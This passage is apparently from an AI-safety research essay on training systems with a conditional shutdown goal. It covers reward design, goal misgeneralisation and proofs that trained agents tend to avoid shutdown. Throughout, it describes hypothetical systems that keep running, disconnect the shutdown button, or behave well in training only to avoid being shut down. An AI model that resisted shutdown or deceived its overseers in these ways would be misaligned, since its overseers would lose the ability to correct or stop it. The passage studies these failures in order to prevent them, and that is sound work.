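Developers might instead leave out the penalty and have the training software end the episode whenever the label appears. A system that expects to earn 10 by continuing would then lose 10 by gaining the capability, so it would learn to avoid the label. But it would never learn to shut itself down, because the software would always end the episode first. A system that gained the capability without triggering the label would have no reason to stop. If the rewards for running were negative, the system would try to trigger the label to end the episode.

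### Negative rewards as a tripwire

Martin and colleagues suggest that an agent with negative rewards might serve as a tripwire. It would destroy itself once it became able to, instead of improving itself until it was a threat. They think this could be more robust than other tripwires because nobody would have to specify or enforce a condition that a clever agent might get around. They call the proposal tentative, and warn that a suicidal agent would be dangerous and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

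Goldstein and Robinson cite this work as a possible remedy for a system that learns to value pressing its shutdown button instead of being off. If the reward function penalizes every moment of running, pressing a disconnected button doesn't stop the penalty. This remedy is available only for a plain shutdown goal. Under a conditional goal, harmless running has to earn more reward than shutdown, so developers can't penalize all running.

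Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk of death on the path it is following approaches zero, whatever the true risk. AIXI learns about its environment from experience, but it can never experience its own death, so each time it survives a risk, it becomes more confident that there was none. It can still believe that an action it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

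The same asymmetry could affect a system that keeps learning after its release. For example, the system might start out giving equal odds to the possibilities that the off command works 90 per cent of the time and that it never works. After one failed attempt, it would give the first possibility a probability of about 9 per cent, and after a second, about 1 per cent. A success would be evidence that the command works, but the system would no longer be running to learn from it. A capable system might therefore give up on an off command that usually works. Training over many separate episodes avoids this, because the training software records the successes and uses them to adjust the weights.

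### Limits on risk

So far, the reward for harmless running has stood for all the useful work a system does. In practice, developers would have a separate reward for the task and want to combine it with the conditional goal. They might want the system to do as much work as it can while keeping the chance that it runs with the dangerous capability below some limit.

A single Markov reward can't express the instruction "do not develop a dangerous capability, or shut down", except in special cases. Skalse and Abate prove that if one reward function reproduces a ranking of policies based on several rewards, the ranking must come from a weighted sum of those rewards. This excludes hard limits and strict priority, where a second reward is used only to choose between policies that do equally well on the first.

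A weighted sum cannot always make a system choose the best policy within a risk limit, as an invented example shows. A careful plan earns 100 with no risk of running with the capability, and a bold plan earns 110 with a 1 per cent risk. The developers will accept a risk of 0.1 per cent. The system does best within that limit by choosing the bold plan one time in ten, which earns 101 on average. But a weighted sum attaches a fixed penalty to each percentage point of risk. The system always chooses the bold plan if the penalty is less than 10 and the careful plan if it is more. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two plans scores the same, so the system has no reason to respect the limit.

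Losing strict priority matters less, since strict priority would make the system too cautious to be useful. A Markov reward can express the weighted combination in the three-level goal. But developers who use weights instead of strict priority give up a firm limit on risk and have to choose the weights again whenever the available plans change.

Skalse and Abate point to a different kind of training, in which existing algorithms handle strict priorities and hard limits by keeping the rewards separate. These algorithms would remove one obstacle to the conditional goal, but each still needs a signal for the dangerous capability as one of its rewards.

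### The branch that training never reaches

Even a perfect reward function can teach a system only about situations that arise in training. In one of their proofs, Skalse and Abate write a policy's expected return as the sum, over every pair of state and action, of the reward for that pair multiplied by the expected number of visits to it, with later visits discounted. If the system never has the capability during training, the number of visits to capable states is zero, so the return is the same whether the penalty for running in them is 2 or 2 million. Two policies that differ only in what they do once the system has the capability therefore get identical scores, and the reward does not favor the one that shuts down.

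An agent that rarely encounters the capability in training gets very little signal to shut down when it appears. In the worked example, shutting down immediately earns 20 more than running on in an episode where the capability is present from the start. If that happens in one episode out of 100,000, it adds only 0.0002 to the average return, compared with about 10 from ordinary work. If training lasts for 10,000 episodes, there is a 90 per cent chance that the capability never appears.

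The better a system learns to avoid the dangerous capability, the fewer chances it has in training to practise shutting down after developing it. Developers could let it develop the capability more often, but then they would be deliberately producing what they wanted to prevent.

Developers could instead simulate the trigger. If 5 per cent of training episodes began with the label "capable" already on, the choice between shutting down and continuing to run would change the average return by 1, enough to affect training. These episodes would not teach the system to avoid the capability, since nothing it did turned the label on. To teach that, developers would need other episodes in which the system could acquire the capability but earned more by declining.

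The simulated trigger could be a plain signal, such as a message that the system has failed a safety test. This is easy to produce, but it teaches the system to shut down when somebody sends the signal, and the goal is most needed when nobody else has noticed the capability.

Alternatively, the trigger could be a harmless skill that stands in for hacking, such as opening a lock in a toy program. The system would then have to notice its own new ability, as it would with the real capability. Developers could use dozens of such skills and hold some back from training, to test whether the system also shuts down when it gains one of those.

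In a comment on Goldstein and Robinson's draft, Gwern objected to any training of this kind. He argued that a model that has learned many different tasks would learn to press the shutdown button only in the environment where pressing it is rewarded. It would recognise almost immediately that every other task, and any real deployment, was a different situation, and would have no reason to look for the button there. He thought training a system with contradictory commands would fail in the same way, because the model would treat them as one more special case.

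Varying the stand-in skills would make this less likely, since no single setting would identify the episodes that reward shutdown. Some related evidence suggests that training about shutdown can carry over to new settings. Agents trained with DReST to be neutral about when they shut down stayed mostly neutral in gridworlds they had not seen. But those gridworlds were much more like the training ones than a real dangerous capability is like a harmless stand-in.

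*Reward Function Design* gives a reason the lesson might also fade. In its example, an animal's brain penalises the sight of a spider but can't directly detect a nearby spider that is out of view. The two situations are alike, so at first the animal avoids both. But if the penalty comes only from seeing the spider, the animal eventually learns the difference and stops minding the hidden one. The post argues that human brains avoid this because the penalty itself extends to similar situations.

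A system that continued to learn after its release might shut down the first few times a real capability resembled one of the stand-ins. But if the reward function recognised only the stand-ins, the system would not be penalised for running with the real capability, and further training would gradually remove the habit of shutting down. Developers could freeze the system's weights before release, or keep mixing simulated triggers into its later training. Continued training on simulated triggers would preserve the response to the stand-ins, but the system could still learn to distinguish the real capability from them.

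For hacking, the shortage may now be of examples in the harmless state instead. A developer who started with a model that could already hack could give it any number of episodes in the capable state, but none in which it was truly harmless. If the label was accurate, training would teach the model to shut down every time, and the model would never encounter the reward for harmless work.

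## Would trained systems and their makers keep to the goal?

Even if developers label the dangerous capability accurately and use a reward function that ranks the outcomes correctly, the trained system may not have the conditional goal, because different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. If the system has the goal and shuts down, people can restart it or train a replacement that stops less easily. Other shutdown proposals have both problems, but the first is more likely with the conditional goal than with a plain shutdown goal, because most of the conditional goal's training rewards the system for continuing to operate.

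### A condition that an agent failed to learn

In goal misgeneralisation, a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes several cases. In the one closest to a conditional goal, an agent moves around a grid that contains apples, shields and monsters. It earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. If it is carrying a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best policy is therefore to collect shields while there are monsters, and apples once there are none.

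The researchers trained one agent in games of 25 steps and tested it in games of 200. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the agent had little chance to learn what to do without them. In the longer games, it often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. It was still good at moving around and picking things up, but the reward function had never given it any reward for collecting a shield. Agents trained in games of 100 steps did see stretches without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained in games of 200.

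A system trained to work while it is harmless and shut down once it is capable could miss its condition in the same way. If developers use simulated triggers, such as a message that the system has failed a safety test, all the goals in this table could lead to the same behaviour in training:

| Goal the system learns | What it does when a real capability arises |
|---|---|
| Work while harmless, and shut down once capable | Shuts down |
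| Work, and shut down when the test message appears | Runs until somebody sends the message |
| Work, and shut down in anything that looks like a training exercise | Keeps running |
| Work, and press the button when the trigger appears | May disconnect the button before pressing it |
| Work, and pass the developers' tests | Keeps running if it expects no test |

Gwern objects that a model would press the button only in the environment that rewards it, which amounts to predicting that training would produce the goal in the third row. The last row is the most worrying because the system would know what its developers wanted. Shah and colleagues describe such a system, which behaves well in training because it knows that people may otherwise shut it down. Its training record would look the same as that of a system with the intended goal.

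A penalty after training does not necessarily correct the mistake. In another experiment, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a set order, and during training it could follow a partner that knew the order. The researchers then swapped in a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following it and did far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could observe that its rewards had turned negative. A system that had learned to keep working might likewise observe the penalty for running with the capability and still keep working.

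These experiments show that goal misgeneralisation happens, but not how often it does. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce it, and they say such examples reveal little about how likely misgeneralisation is in practice.

### How often training has to show the difference

More varied training fixed the agent that collected shields, so it matters how many cases a system needs to see in which the intended goal and the wrong one lead to different actions. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, using a simulated mouse that searches a maze for cheese. The cheese was usually in the top-left corner, so going to the corner earned nearly as much reward as going to the cheese.

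With ordinary training on a fixed mix of mazes, the mouse learned the wrong goal unless the cheese was somewhere else in at least about 10 per cent of them. The threshold was similar in a harder task with keys and chests. In a third task, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1 per cent was enough. Starting 5 per cent of training episodes with the "capable" label already on, as in the earlier invented example, would have been enough in one of these three tasks and probably too little in the other two. The thresholds for a language model could be very different, but these results are a reason not to assume that a small share of shutdown exercises will be enough.

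Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy based on regret, which is the gap between the reward a system gets in a situation and the most it could have got there. An automated adversary searches for situations with high regret and adds more of them to training.

The earlier three-state reward machine shows how this would work for a conditional goal. In it, harmless running was worth 10, shutdown 0, and running with the capability −20. A system that never shuts down has no regret in harmless episodes and a regret of 20 in episodes where it starts out capable. If capable episodes make up 5 per cent of the mix, its average regret is only 1, which imperfect training might not correct. The adversary would instead choose capable episodes until the system learned to shut down in them. If the system then began to shut down in every episode, its regret in harmless episodes would be 10, and the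 adversary would choose those again.

In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods taught the right goal when only 1 per cent of the original mazes had the cheese outside the corner. Some failed when such mazes were rarer. In the task with keys and chests, one method did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of how much reward the mouse could have got was inaccurate.

The researchers prove that an ideal version of the method prevents goal misgeneralisation, but only in situations that the adversary can produce and the developers can reward correctly. For a conditional shutdown goal, the adversary could produce test messages and harmless stand-in skills, but it could produce the real capability only by giving it to the system. As the last section described, training never reaches the branch in which the system has the real capability. A better choice of exercises narrows this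 gap but does not close it.

### When the situation is entirely new

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, studied what a system might do about shutdown in a situation its training did not cover. They define a system's "training-compatible goal set" as the goals, represented by reward functions, under which everything the trained system does in its training situations is optimal.

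The paper's example is a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so the set of goals consistent with training includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level".

In Krakovna and Kramar's "shutdown setting", the agent reaches a new state where it can shut down or do something else. The off state gives its reward once. The agent can return to some of the other states and collect their reward each time, although later rewards count for less.

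The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose that a learned goal gives 10 for shutting down and 3 for each step in a certain room. With a discount of 0.5, staying in the room forever is worth 3 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 6, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth 3 and staying is worth 10 × 2 = 20, so the agent stays. The agent never visited either state in training, so the swapped goal fits the training exactly as well as the original.

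If there are three such rooms, every goal that favours shutdown has three partners that don't, one for each room. At least three quarters of the goals in each such group then avoid shutdown. With n rooms the share is at least n ÷ (n + 1), so with nine rooms it is at least 90 per cent. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown, on these assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal in training, and every goal in the compatible set is equally likely to be the one it learns.
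- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent gives enough weight to the future for returning to a state to be worth more than visiting it once.
- The agent can't get from the new state to any state it visited in training.

This result still applies to the conditional goal despite its either-or form, because the theorem covers all the goals that fit the training, and the conditional goal is only one of them. The setting also resembles the case developers would add the shutdown clause for, where a system that has always been harmless finds that it can do something new and dangerous.

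Training with simulated triggers would break two of the proof's assumptions, because the system would already have visited the off state and would have learned that running can earn a negative reward. The proof would no longer apply, but the problem could remain. Suppose training has fixed the value of the off state at 0, and a newly capable system can either shut down or move to one of three unfamiliar states and stay there. If its learned goal is equally likely to give each of these states a positive or a negative reward, independently of the others, shutdown is the best choice only when all three rewards are negative, which has a probability of 0.5³, or one in eight.

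That calculation and the theorem both treat the rewards of unfamiliar states as if they were random. Thorstad rejects this assumption. He asks the reader to imagine finding an unattended albino snake. You could steal it, kill it, use it to frighten children or walk away, but having all these options hardly lowers the chance that you will walk away, because you have learned something about theft. AI systems also learn general features of situations, so one that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, a system may learn from experience that it should honour a shutdown request, even in a state it has never seen.

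Another recent criticism concerns the theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues that Krakovna and Kramar build on. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that knowing what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values reveals little about what it will actually do.

Thorstad's criticism is convincing about the equal odds, and experiments support it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, mostly ones that had not been used in its training. The training did not determine how the agents should choose, but their choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a single score, and the scores correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in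 about 90 per cent of the pairs they had held back.

This is also some evidence against Gwern's prediction, since the agents kept pursuing their goals in mazes unlike those they were trained in. But the agents were far simpler than a language model, and their goals were not always the ones a designer would have chosen. They usually followed shape over colour, so if the developers had cared about colour, the agents would have consistently pursued the wrong goal. Similarly, a model in shutdown exercises might respond to the wording of a test message because it is the most noticeable feature, when the developers care about an ability that nobody can see.

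The plain shutdown goal has an advantage if a system carries over only the most general lesson of its training. Every episode under that goal rewards shutting down, so the system still tends to shut down. Under the conditional goal with a task, nearly every episode rewards continuing to work, so a system that loses the shutdown exception keeps running with the dangerous capability.

### Putting the goal in words

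A co-author of the 2023 draft, replying to Gwern, recommended language agents, which take their goal in words, as much safer than generalist models like Gato, which learn many separate tasks in training. "Your goal is to be shut down" is a fairly definite instruction compared with "promote human flourishing", although the co-author acknowledged that the details could be difficult.

This reply weakens Gwern's objection. A written goal is present in every task, so the agent does not have to generalise from one special environment. Developers can also write an exception into a sentence much more easily than into a reward function. But the conditional sentence is less definite than the plain one because it has to name the dangerous capability. The agent also follows the sentence only because of how developers trained the underlying model, so goal misgeneralisation can affect how it understands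 the words.

Shah and colleagues found an example in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They asked it to work out sums such as x + y − 3 by first asking a user for the unknown values. In the prompt, they told Gopher to give the answer once it knew all the values, and included ten worked examples, each with two unknowns. Gopher did well with one or three unknowns. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it often asked a needless question such as "What's 6?" before answering. It followed the pattern of the examples, which all began with a question, instead of the written instruction.

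Current models are much more capable and would probably not make this particular mistake, but the mechanism still matters for a conditional goal. If a prompt states the goal and then gives ten examples of the agent working and none of it shutting down, the examples support "always keep working" as strongly as they support the written rule.

Earlier training can also compete with a written goal. Conitzer warns that a model trained always to complete its objectives might put off shutdown. Brown and Young's results suggest how such a habit could survive later training. They trained some agents to find one object and then a different one. These agents kept valuing features of the first object even when the second stage of training did not reward those features. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more, and they valued the new feature less than they would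 have without the overlap.

A language model's training could have the same structure. Developers first reward the model for finishing tasks, then reward it for finishing them only if it lacks the dangerous capability. Because both stages reward finishing tasks and only the second includes the condition, the second stage might strengthen the old habit and teach the condition only weakly. This is an extrapolation from small networks in mazes, and nobody has tested it for shutdown. The order of the stages made a large difference in some of Brown and Young's cases, so developers could try teaching the shutdown condition before the habit of finishing tasks forms.

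*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports that current language models mostly comply when told to shut down, but none does so every time, and some put unfinished work first. A conditional goal requires more, because the system has to recognise a dangerous capability and stop without being told.

Developers can reduce the risk without knowing exactly which goal a system has learned. Shah and colleagues suggest training several models that all do well in training and handing the decision to people when the models disagree. If nine models would keep running and one would shut down, people would have reason to look for a new capability. Shah and colleagues warn that this method becomes too cautious if every model has to agree before the system may act. It also fails if all the models have learned the same wrong goal, which is likely if they saw the same few exercises. Another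 suggestion is to examine models' internal workings and choose one that behaves well for the right reasons, though a model might learn to deceive that examination too.

### What people do after a shutdown

Even a system that keeps to its goal protects people only if they respond sensibly when it stops. Conitzer's theorem about the plain goal assumes that developers immediately stop creating stronger systems once a system shuts itself down, and he doubts they would.

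He thinks developers could reasonably turn the system back on if they had first studied the shutdown and learned something that made them comfortable continuing. If they simply made shutdown harder and tried again, the failsafe would have been pointless. He worries about an arms race in which firms keep strengthening the inner sandbox to get the system to do its job, even after its abilities have reached an uncomfortable level. Even if developers studied each shutdown, a capability that nobody had anticipated could still emerge.

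With a conditional goal, developers would more likely change the trigger. After a shutdown they might decide that the test was too sensitive, raise the threshold and retrain. Each decision could be defensible and the series still dangerous. If every such change carried a 5 per cent chance of releasing a system that was dangerous after all, and the chances were independent, ten changes would carry a risk of

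1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The developers might also remove the goal unintentionally. A system that shuts down in the middle of a customer's project looks faulty. If engineers retrain it after every complaint and keep the versions that shut down least often, they are selecting for systems that ignore the condition. Users would also work against the goal. Gwern expected people to make tremendous efforts to disable such an annoying safety mechanism, using jailbreak prompts and other attacks.

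The closest evidence about firms is how they have treated their own capability thresholds. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, and Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1. Each firm responded by limiting what people could do with its model, but kept the model in use.

The firms made these decisions, and neither has described its model as having a shutdown goal, so the cases are no evidence about whether a system would keep to one. They also do not show that the firms acted wrongly, since good safeguards may be a better response than shutdown when a model is also useful for defence. They do suggest that a firm could have a commercial reason to change or remove a conditional goal. If Astra had shut itself down on meeting the Critical definition, OpenAI would have had to change the trigger or remove the goal to offer it to customers.

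A firm that expected to face this choice might never install the goal, because it could cost the firm the whole product.

Developers could make restarts harder by agreeing in advance what they would have to learn before turning the system back on, or by giving that decision to somebody with no stake in the product. The rival proposals depend just as much on developers' restraint. A system that is indifferent to shutdown stops only if people shut it down, and they may not want to while it is earning money. The conditional goal at least makes stopping the default, so people who want to carry on have to restart the system.
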